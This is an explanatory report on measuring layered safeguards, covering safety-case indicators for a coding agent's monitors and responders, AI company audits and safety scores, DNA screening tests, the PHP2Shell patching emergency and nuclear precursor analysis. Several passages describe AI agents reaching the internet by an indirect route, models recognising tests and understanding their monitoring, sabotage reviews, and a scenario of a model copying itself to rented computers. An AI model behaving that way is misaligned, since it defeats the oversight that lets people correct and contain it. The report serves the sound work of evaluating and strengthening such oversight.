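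Written assumptions go out of date, but engineers have traditionally finished a safety case before a system enters service and rarely revised it afterwards. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose linking the safety case to measurements taken while the system is running. They apply the idea to aircraft that taxi by themselves, deriving indicators from the safety case and using the results to update the estimate of risk. Developers of autonomous vehicles use safety performance indicators similarly. Each indicator has a limit, and crossing it means a particular claim in the safety case may be false. Researchers have proposed the same approach for the most capable AI models, since a new version of a model can undermine an argument written for the old one.

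### A safety case for the coding agent

Suppose the company decides to accept the agent if no more than 4% of its harmful commands cause damage. The safety case depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Indicator | Current value | Limit that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automatic check misses few harmful commands | Share of planted commands that it lets through | 5% | Above 7% |
| The log monitor catches what the check misses | Share it flags among commands that get past the check | 60% | Below 55% |
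| Responders act before the damage is done | Share of flagged planted commands that they stop in time | 90% | Below 80% |
| The test environment has no network | Hourly attempts to reach the internet from inside | None succeed | Any success |

While the fourth assumption holds, the first three indicators give the overall result:

share that do damage = check's miss rate × (1 − share flagged × share stopped in time)

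With the current values, this is 5% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or 2.3%. If all three indicators drifted to their limits, it would be 7% × (1 − 0.55 × 0.8), or 3.9%, which still meets the target. If separate teams each chose a reasonable-looking limit for their own layer, the combination could easily miss the target.

Now the company installs the faster model, which finishes most tasks before a responder has read the alert. The first two indicators don't change, but responders now stop only 10% of the flagged commands in time, so the share that do damage rises to 4.7%. The third indicator reveals the problem in the first round of planted commands, because it depends on the speed of both the agent and the staff. This is the most direct way to detect misaligned layers, but it works only if someone has written the assumption down.

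The second indicator takes care to measure, because if testers plant 200 harmful commands, the check misses only about 10, too few to judge the monitor. A better test uses 200 commands that have already got past the check. If testers treat a result below 55% as a sign of decline, they would detect a drop in the monitor's catch rate from 60% to 50% about nine times in ten. If the rate were still 60%, they would get a false alarm about one time in 15. Testers have to update this set of commands whenever the check changes.

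Reopening the safety case also has to lead to a decision about whether the agent keeps running. OpenAI's security tool raised a correct alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the run continued. The safety case should therefore name the person who makes this decision and set a deadline for it. The easiest response to a crossed limit is to change the limit, so the safety case should also record every such change.

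### What the indicators can miss

An indicator can stay within its limit while the assumption behind it is false. For example, hourly attempts to connect directly would probably not have revealed the indirect route that OpenAI's agents used.

Other assumptions have no trustworthy indicator yet. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a formal model of the risk from misaligned AI, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand its monitoring better, than its researchers believe. The company also accepts that its measures of test recognition are imperfect. If a safety case depends on models not recognising tests, the company should mark that assumption as unmeasured and rely less on the layers that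 need it.

The same risk report disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from already known types of chemical and biological weapons. If the classifier was not receiving some of the traffic, a daily comparison of requests served with requests scored could have shown this within days. Planted requests could expose other kinds of gaps as well.

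The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's report because the company had revealed mistakes it did not have to disclose. Readers who hold each admission against the company would give its competitors a reason to admit less.

### Scores for disclosure and scores for protection

Several organisations grade AI companies on their safety practices or their openness about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle of the range.

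The average had been 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the criteria. That edition also covered some companies for the first time, including xAI. Companies that had taken part before also scored lower, with Amazon down 2 points and Mistral down 37, so the change in sample probably doesn't explain the whole fall. It is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

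Little of the index score concerns safeguards. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, electricity and water. Five cover protections for the model itself, including whether the developer publishes results on how well they work. A company could earn credit for publishing a miss rate of 50%, but not for an excellent filter with no published results. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures reporting effort. IBM's score of 95 is therefore not evidence that its safeguards stop more attacks than Google's.

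The index is more useful for showing which evidence is missing. How people use models after release was one of the topics companies were most secretive about, and usage figures are the denominators for failure rates.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than disclosure. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Five companies answered a survey. The experts chose their own weights. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades are based largely on public policies, research, reporting and companies' own disclosures.

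One of the six areas, current harms, comes closer to measuring protection because it includes safety benchmark results, though it also covers privacy and military use. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- in this area, while Meta received a D-. Meta still ranked above both overall, with better grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by two former OpenAI employees, asked narrower questions that are more directly relevant to layered safeguards. According to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*, it graded five companies on six practices, including how they contain their models, how effective their monitoring is and how far they allow outside review. Google lost marks because it had not yet put its latest safety plans into practice. Distinguishing between plans and their implementation is useful,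 but Guidelight worked from reports about the companies' practices and did not attack the monitors itself.

| Assessment | Sample | Scores | What the scores mostly measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 indicators | 14 to 95 out of 100 | Disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33, on a scale up to 4.3 | A mixture of disclosure, written plans, conduct and some test results |
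| Guidelight | 5 companies, 6 practices | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google D+, xAI D-, Meta F | Reported controls |

None of these scores is a miss rate, so finding out how well a layer protects people requires testing it, as AISI does when it searches for jailbreaks.

### Whether companies keep their commitments

Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated such frameworks on 65 criteria in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that a criterion scored 0% if the framework did not mention it and 100% if the company carried it out in an exemplary way. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* describes a similar assessment in which most companies scored between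 8% and 35%.

Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI's rating did not account for all of the company's safety efforts. The objection is reasonable, since a working but undocumented safeguard would score zero. Users of layered safeguards worry more about the opposite error, where a well-written plan can earn a good score before anyone has carried it out.

Checking whether a company follows its framework should be more informative, but companies can rewrite their frameworks. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without fully meeting that commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth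 level. The 2023 policy had also committed Anthropic to tests for early warning signs, which the 2025 policy did not describe in the same detail. An auditor using the 2025 policy would not find a breach of the 2023 commitment, because the 2025 policy no longer included it.

The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the latest version of Anthropic's policy as a plan of action that the company can change at any time.

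Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. In a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also lists safety decisions that cost the company money. For example, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The delay doesn't show that the safeguards worked, but it is better evidence of concern for safety than a promise, because a company that cared only about appearances would have less reason to accept the cost.

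Rewriting a commitment can be sensible, particularly if the company has learned that the old one would not reduce risk, but other people may have planned around it. Suppose a government decides not to build its own monitoring capacity because developers have promised to pause at a certain danger level. If the developers withdraw the promise and the government doesn't revisit its decision, the government is relying on a safeguard that is no longer promised, even though each organisation is following its current policy. Compliance studies should therefore track each promise from the date a company made it and record whether the company kept it, broke it or changed it before it fell due.

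### What auditors need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Few assessments meet this standard. Most rely on public information and publicly available products, and when outsiders get more access, developers can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

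To judge the layers around the coding agent, an auditor would need several kinds of access.

| Evidence | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Logs | Whether the check ran on every command, and how long responders took at night and at weekends |
| Configurations and version records | Whether the check in use is the one that passed the tests |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedure, and which alerts they have learned to ignore |
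| Unreleased models | Whether agents used inside the company have the same safeguards as those sold to customers |
| Earlier drafts and internal criticism | Which doubts the company left out of its published report |

Anthropic has given METR some unpublished information for its reviews. In 2025, METR reviewed how likely one of the company's models was to sabotage its work. Anthropic provided an unredacted version of its own report, a draft of an internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later model, METR (2026) read five passages that were left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. These reviews mainly test the company's reasoning, so a reviewer can find a gap in an argument but may not learn that a log monitor has been switched off.

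Access has since grown. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents and found weaknesses that current models would struggle to exploit. METR also received about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees for a November report on the speed of Anthropic's AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates.

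Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold research methods, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the share of alerts that staff answer within an hour, because a competitor would learn very little from that figure.

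Anthropic has also given METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can't read everything, but with a random sample of 300 alerts they could estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, the share that staff answered in time, however many alerts there were in total. This works only if the auditors draw the sample themselves, as the first set of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation showed. Krell's objection is much stronger for rare failures, which a sample of 300 would probably miss.

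Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and more than 30 co-authors have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Labels like these would help readers tell a review of documents from an inspection of working systems, since people now call both audits.

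### Whistleblowers and layers that exist only on paper

Employees may know that a safeguard described in company documents does not exist in practice. Suppose the coding company's policy requires two responders to be on duty at all hours, but nobody has worked the night shift since a budget cut. An auditor who read the policy and the organisation chart and visited at noon would have reason to think the layer was in place. A responder would know that the night shift was unstaffed, and could tell the auditor to check how long overnight alerts waited for an answer.

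An employee's report is often more useful as a lead than as a measurement, because the employee may see only part of the system, misunderstand another team's work or have a grievance. An auditor can usually settle the matter by checking the records the employee points to, which the auditor might not otherwise have thought to request.

A company can have a whistleblower policy that its employees do not feel able to use. Wan and colleagues ask only whether a company discloses a policy. The Future of Life Institute also examined the quality of the policies and the companies' conduct. It rated Meta's policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. It found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

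CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, auditors' interviews are less useful if staff think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly. Agreements between auditors and companies could reduce this problem by stating which information employees may share, as METR's recent agreement with Anthropic does.

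A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the layers work, that employees don't know about the channel, or that they don't trust it.

### Auditor independence

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules to protect them.

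Refusing payment only partly removes these conflicts. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but its work depends on the access and free model use they provide. Brundage hopes that large customers and insurers will demand audits. An insurer that has to pay for an AI system's failures would want an accurate audit, so this demand could improve auditors' incentives. It would help less with the worst catastrophes, whose costs could far exceed what any insurer would agree to cover.

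*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Shared beliefs could affect which risks an auditor looks for and how it interprets ambiguous evidence. Having two auditors with different backgrounds examine the same records would be a better safeguard than looking for an auditor with no opinions, and would also show how much the findings depend on the auditor.

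### Box-ticking

An audit may check only that a company has the right documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more thorough audits, but companies often commit to less than it proposes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments to external review. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, received 90% for committing to annual external audits of compliance. Anthropic received 75% for committing to roughly annual reviews, but these cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI received 50% because it promised outside tests of its safeguards and security but no audit of whether it follows its framework. Cohere received 25% and Microsoft 10%.

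OpenAI's promise may tell outsiders more about whether its layered safeguards work than the higher-scoring promises do. An auditor who checks procedures could confirm that the coding company requires responders to read every alert within an hour, and that they mark every alert as read. But responders who click through alerts without reading them would pass that audit. Planting 20 harmful commands over a weekend would be more likely to catch them.

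Supporters of procedural audits can reply that outcomes are much harder to audit. Evaluators told NPR that test results often provide little information about how a system will behave in other settings, and that the problem gets worse when several agents work together. A procedural check can also be very effective if it covers the right procedure, such as confirming before each test that a supposedly closed environment has no internet connection.

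A draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to have third parties audit each year whether they followed their own safety protocols, starting after a delay to let the small auditing industry grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law instead relies on companies to disclose their practices and gives government bodies a role in verifying them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without required outside verification, officials may enforce the law only in egregious cases. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) views the law more favourably but agrees that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A developer with undemanding protocols could have passed the draft's audits easily, a weakness they share with other compliance studies. An auditor would also have to test whether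 the protocols reduce harm.

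## Tests and surveys of defences outside AI companies

Even a thorough audit of an AI company doesn't show what happens after a harmful request gets past its safeguards. People then depend on defences that AI companies don't run, such as DNA suppliers that screen orders, programmers who repair software, banks that look for fraud, and emergency services. Bengio and colleagues find that most measures for making society resilient to AI are untested.

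### How a defence weakens without changing

Suppose criminals pretending to be customers phone a bank 1,000 times a month, and staff stop 98% of the calls, so 20 succeed. Voice-cloning software then lets the criminals make 10,000 calls a month, while the bank keeps the same staff, training and rules. If staff still stop 98%, 200 calls succeed. If the cloned voices are also more convincing and staff stop only 95%, 500 succeed.

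AI can also overload a defence by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. For example, a team that can repair ten flaws a month can keep up with eight reports a month. If reports rise by 1,000%, to 88, its backlog grows by 78 a month. Finding flaws before attackers do helps defenders only if someone has time to repair them.

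Other defences rely on an attack being too difficult. In 2024, a developer working on PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, found signs of a flaw in how the language handles running out of memory. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), nobody had confirmed a way to exploit the flaw, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the project could not agree on one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and had identified an exploitable version of the flaw by 11 August. A researcher at another security company said that no attacker could have used the bug before, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The researcher may be giving AI too much credit, because a person decided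 where to look. But the project had put off the repair partly because an attack seemed impractical, and by 2026 an attack had become practical.

Governments are best placed to find out when this happens, partly because nobody else has enough reason to. A DNA supplier that tests its screening pays the whole cost, while other people get most of the benefit. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the point that organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are diffuse. Governments can also warn the police about test orders, combine reports from competitors, and require companies to supply figures. But they are not neutral, since a poor result may embarrass the ministry responsible. They have also left much of the work to others so far, and private companies produced most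 of the figures below.

### Test orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The comparison becomes less reliable if AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this and found that some redesigned versions could evade the screening software, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

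In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools, which their developers had already repaired, on the harder problem of orders that contain only short pieces of the redesigned material. Two tools detected these pieces robustly without further changes and did better than the US screening framework requires. The other two improved after an upgrade. This was a better test than repeating the original cases, but the result is only a count of tools, and a supplier needs to know what share of dangerous orders its own tool would miss. Horvitz also works at Microsoft, so a repeat by an unconnected team would add some confidence.

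A good screening tool is no help if the DNA supplier ignores its alerts or never installed it, and the only way to test for that is to place orders. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed the study's methods, but several unpublished studies involving industry and governments supported its general conclusion. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a more formal design, in which biologists would invent sequences and customers, then submit orders through suppliers' normal systems. The organisers would consult suppliers, law enforcement and security agencies while designing the tests, and would make the results anonymous.

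Anonymity protects reputations, and IFP argues that a public list of suppliers that screen would also show attackers which ones don't. By 2030, IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, each of these catches 90% of dangerous orders, and a buyer who can't tell which ones screen places three orders at random. Each order has a 72% chance of being stopped. The chance that at least one order gets through is 63%, but the chance that at least one supplier flags the buyer is 98%.

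The second figure is more encouraging, but it helps only if suppliers report suspicious orders and someone connects the reports. Testing one supplier can't measure that. A government could test it by placing related orders with several suppliers and seeing whether anyone notices. The calculation also assumes that suppliers' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if they use the same software.

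Testers also have to choose which suppliers to include. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the others may screen without disclosing it. A test limited to volunteers would probably make the industry look better than it is. A regulator would need the names of the suppliers that failed, even if nobody else saw them.

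Testers of nucleic acid screening tools cannot always tell what counts as a miss. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an industry working group had four tool developers screen sequences to build a prototype test set. The work was difficult because biological risks are varied and their definitions ambiguous. The definitions are also changing. A US standard was due to shift on 13 October 2026 from judging a sequence by what it resembles to judging it by what it does, but the promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October, according to Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*. A tool could therefore go from passing to failing with no change in its software. Testers could avoid mistaking this for drift by scoring results under both definitions for a while.

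Tests can lead to repairs more reliably if someone can enforce the standard. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends basing enforceable US requirements on benchmarks from NIST, the federal standards agency. The current US screening policy covers only federally funded science (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* reports that suppliers themselves are asking for binding rules.

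### PHP2Shell as a test of patching

Test orders measure one defence on a day the tester chooses, whereas a real emergency puts many defences under pressure at once, including some that nobody thought to test. PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP, one of them first noticed in 2024, that could let attackers run their own code on a web server without a password. @IT gives the dates of the private reports, Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reconstructs the final hours, and Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) covers the first attacks.

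| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time before or after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the exploitable flaw to the PHP project | 71 days before |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws | 4 days before |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers leak, without technical details | 23 hours before |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of a working attack | 18 hours before |
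| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell | 10 hours before |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Another company releases repaired software too early | 6 hours before |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix | |
| 26 October | The US cyber agency CISA lists the flaws as actively exploited | 5 days after |

The first known attack attempt came three days before the leaks, which received most of the attention. There may have been earlier attempts, because decoy servers record only the attackers who try them. Amazon does not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Even if the flaws had been kept completely secret on 20 October, defenders would not have started before attackers did.

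Counts of attack attempts are a poor measure of danger. By midday on 22 October, Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third were labelled as defensive checks. Some of those labels may be false, but many organisations were scanning for the flaws to fix them.

The best figures on repairs come from Censys, a company that scans the internet. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* gives Censys's counts for the morning of 26 October.

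| PHP services | Number | Share of all services |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed version | About 11 million | 11% |
| Vulnerable, with a ready-made update available | About 8.8 million | 9% |
| Running PHP 8.1 or older, with no official release of the fix | About 24 million | 23% |
| Version hidden | About 58.4 million | 57% |

Among services that reveal their version, only about a quarter had the fix. Among those that could install a finished update, the share was about 56%, which is fairly good for five days. Services that can install an update need different policies from those that can't. Reminders might help an administrator who has not got round to updating, but the owner of a site built on a ten-year-old version may have to rewrite the site.

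Updating also slowed quickly. About 4.3 million services received the fix on each of 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews, but only about 346,000 did in the 24 hours before the count on 26 October. By 30 October, 29.6 million services still showed a vulnerable version, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of the exposed servers remained unpatched on 19 November.

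These counts contain errors that more scanning won't remove. Some Linux distributors patch PHP without changing its version number, so Censys counts patched servers as vulnerable. Most services also hide their version. A government could ask a random sample of owners to check their servers from the inside, then use the results to correct the counts.

Despite the slow repairs, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins after about three weeks and millions of attack attempts. The number was low partly because attackers had to adapt the exploit to each server's configuration. Other layers helped too. Internet company Cloudflare had firewall rules in place about nine hours before the public disclosure, and the UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. Nobody can tell from one event how much each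 of these contributed. If the exploit had been easy to use, patching this slowly might have led to a disaster. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

In another 2026 emergency, attackers may have exploited a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, for up to 64 days before a fix existed (webhosting.today, *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew*, 2026). After a critical WordPress flaw became public in July, the security company Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts to exploit it within days (Jong, *Ninety minutes*, 2026). A government that recorded the same few figures for every critical flaw, such as days from report to fix and the share of systems updated after a week, could eventually see whether patching was improving. Showing that disasters are unlikely would take a long time, because even 20 emergencies in a row without mass break-ins would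 be compatible with a 14% chance of mass break-ins in each.

### Surveys and indicators of readiness

Surveys are cheaper and can cover defences that no emergency has tested yet. The World Economic Forum's survey of cyber preparedness had 409 respondents in 57 countries, or about seven per country. That may be enough to describe opinion overall, but not to compare countries. Even in a random sample, if four of seven respondents in a country considered it well prepared, the share in the population sampled could plausibly be from 18% to 90%.

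A larger survey would still measure perceived readiness. An executive may feel well prepared without knowing that the company's website runs an unsupported version of PHP. Questions about past events are more useful than questions about confidence, because someone can check the answers. For example, a government could ask companies how many days they took to install their last critical update, and then inspect a few companies' records.

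The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces general impressions with indicators of three things:

- vulnerability, or background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk;
- coping capacity, the resources for absorbing a shock and recovering from it;
- adaptive capacity, the longer-term measures that make future harm less likely or less severe.

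In the PHP case, the millions of outdated servers were a vulnerability, the firewall rules were part of coping capacity, and paying people to maintain PHP would add to adaptive capacity. Separating the three is useful because a country can cope well with each emergency while its vulnerability keeps growing.

The first version used Australia as its example. In 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted it to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on Microsoft. A company can increase vulnerability by spreading agents through critical infrastructure, and can increase coping capacity by giving customers tools that detect failures in time to intervene. The extension is sensible because a hospital can't respond to an agent's mistake if the supplier gives it no way to see what the agent did. However, the assessment relied on Microsoft's public documents, which can show that the company offers a monitoring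 tool but not whether customers have switched it on or whether it works.

### Planning and rehearsing for AI crises

Planners also need a list of the capabilities a country would need in a crisis, because indicators only show those it already has. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments rely too much on predicting the most likely crisis. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

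The method starts with four kinds of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI, and concentration of power. For each kind, planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible along three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then judge whether each government capability, such as the power to contain an AI system already in use, would apply to each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Finally, they rate its effectiveness and side effects.

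The pilot rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as illustrative. Most of the capabilities would not be available in time without preparation. Existing institutions seemed better able to handle biological and cyber crises than a loss of control, where some scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. Such a response fails if any one capability fails, which is the reverse of defence in depth. If each of 12 capabilities worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the response would work only 54% of the time.

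Mengesha and colleagues map the capabilities a government needs, but leave it to later work to check which ones a government has. Officials can do some of that checking through exercises. In one of the scenarios Mengesha and colleagues describe, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Officials could rehearse this and record how long it takes to find out who is in charge, which companies to call, and whether the law allows anyone to order a shutdown. An unannounced weekend exercise would be a harder test than one everybody has prepared for.

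An exercise still tests only the scenario its designers chose. During the PHP emergency, Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own guidance on the flaws. A rehearsal could have exposed this weakness only if its designers had thought to include the loss of that website.

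## Records from nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation

Nuclear plants, chemical plants and airlines have recorded safeguard failures for decades, and these records show how often monitoring finds a fault before it causes a disaster. A rehearsal or a single emergency tests a defence only once. At BP's Texas City refinery and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the official indicators looked good while the safeguards deteriorated.

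### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

In the worst nuclear accidents, the fuel overheats and melts. Such core damage is too rare for counts to be useful, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close plants have come to it. Its precursor programme, which makes these estimates, began in summer 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

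NRC staff read the event reports that plants must file and pick out the serious ones. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two measures. After an event such as a loss of power, staff calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as important at one in 10,000 and as significant at one in 1,000.

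Few events reach even the lowest threshold. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports 63,005 events and conditions evaluated between 1969 and 2005, of which 262 exceeded one in a million and 26 exceeded one in 1,000. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period.

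The count alone is a poor guide to danger, because two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total risk. It can also hide a problem with one kind of equipment. Emergency diesel generators failed in 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the record from 1990–92, when more reactors were running. However, Hunter found no statistically significant trend in these failures over the decade.

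### A worked example from Iowa

On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds up to about 130 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety equipment until outside power returned about 25 hours later. *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (Hunter, 2021) estimates the chance that the remaining layers would have failed too.

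The loss of outside power had already happened, so its probability is 1. The analyst then follows every path from there to core damage, multiplies the chances of the failures along each path, and adds up the paths. The result for Duane Arnold reduces to three numbers:

chance of core damage = 1 × 0.0078 × 0.10 = about 0.0008

The 0.0078 is the chance of core damage without the portable generators and pumps that the NRC had ordered plants to keep for extreme events. The 0.10 is the chance that this equipment would have failed to prevent it, and comes from Hunter's totals with and without the equipment. The chance of core damage from the storm was therefore about one in 1,250.

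The likeliest paths show which layers the plant was relying on.

| What else would have had to fail | Chance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesel generators, both high-pressure cooling systems, and the recovery of power within 30 minutes | 2.3 in 10,000 | 35.2% |
| Both diesel generators, the venting of the containment, and the recovery of outside power within 12 hours | 0.9 in 10,000 | 14.6% |
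| Both diesel generators and the portable generators | 0.6 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Both diesel generators, and the operators' decision to declare a long power cut | 0.5 in 10,000 | 7.5% |
| All other paths | 2.1 in 10,000 | 33.2% |

These best guesses add up to about 6.4 in 10,000. Averaging over the uncertainty in each input gives 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range of 1 to 20 in 10,000.

Both diesel generators appear in the four most likely paths, and the storm threatened them together. They depended on cooling water from two supplies, and debris completely clogged the strainer on one and partly clogged the strainer on the other. The analysis assumed that about 13% of such clogging events affect both strainers, and that operators had a one in 1,000 chance of failing to bypass a clogged strainer in time. Once one strainer had clogged, the chance of losing both supplies this way was therefore roughly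 0.13 × 0.001, or one in 8,000, compared with about one in eight without a bypass.

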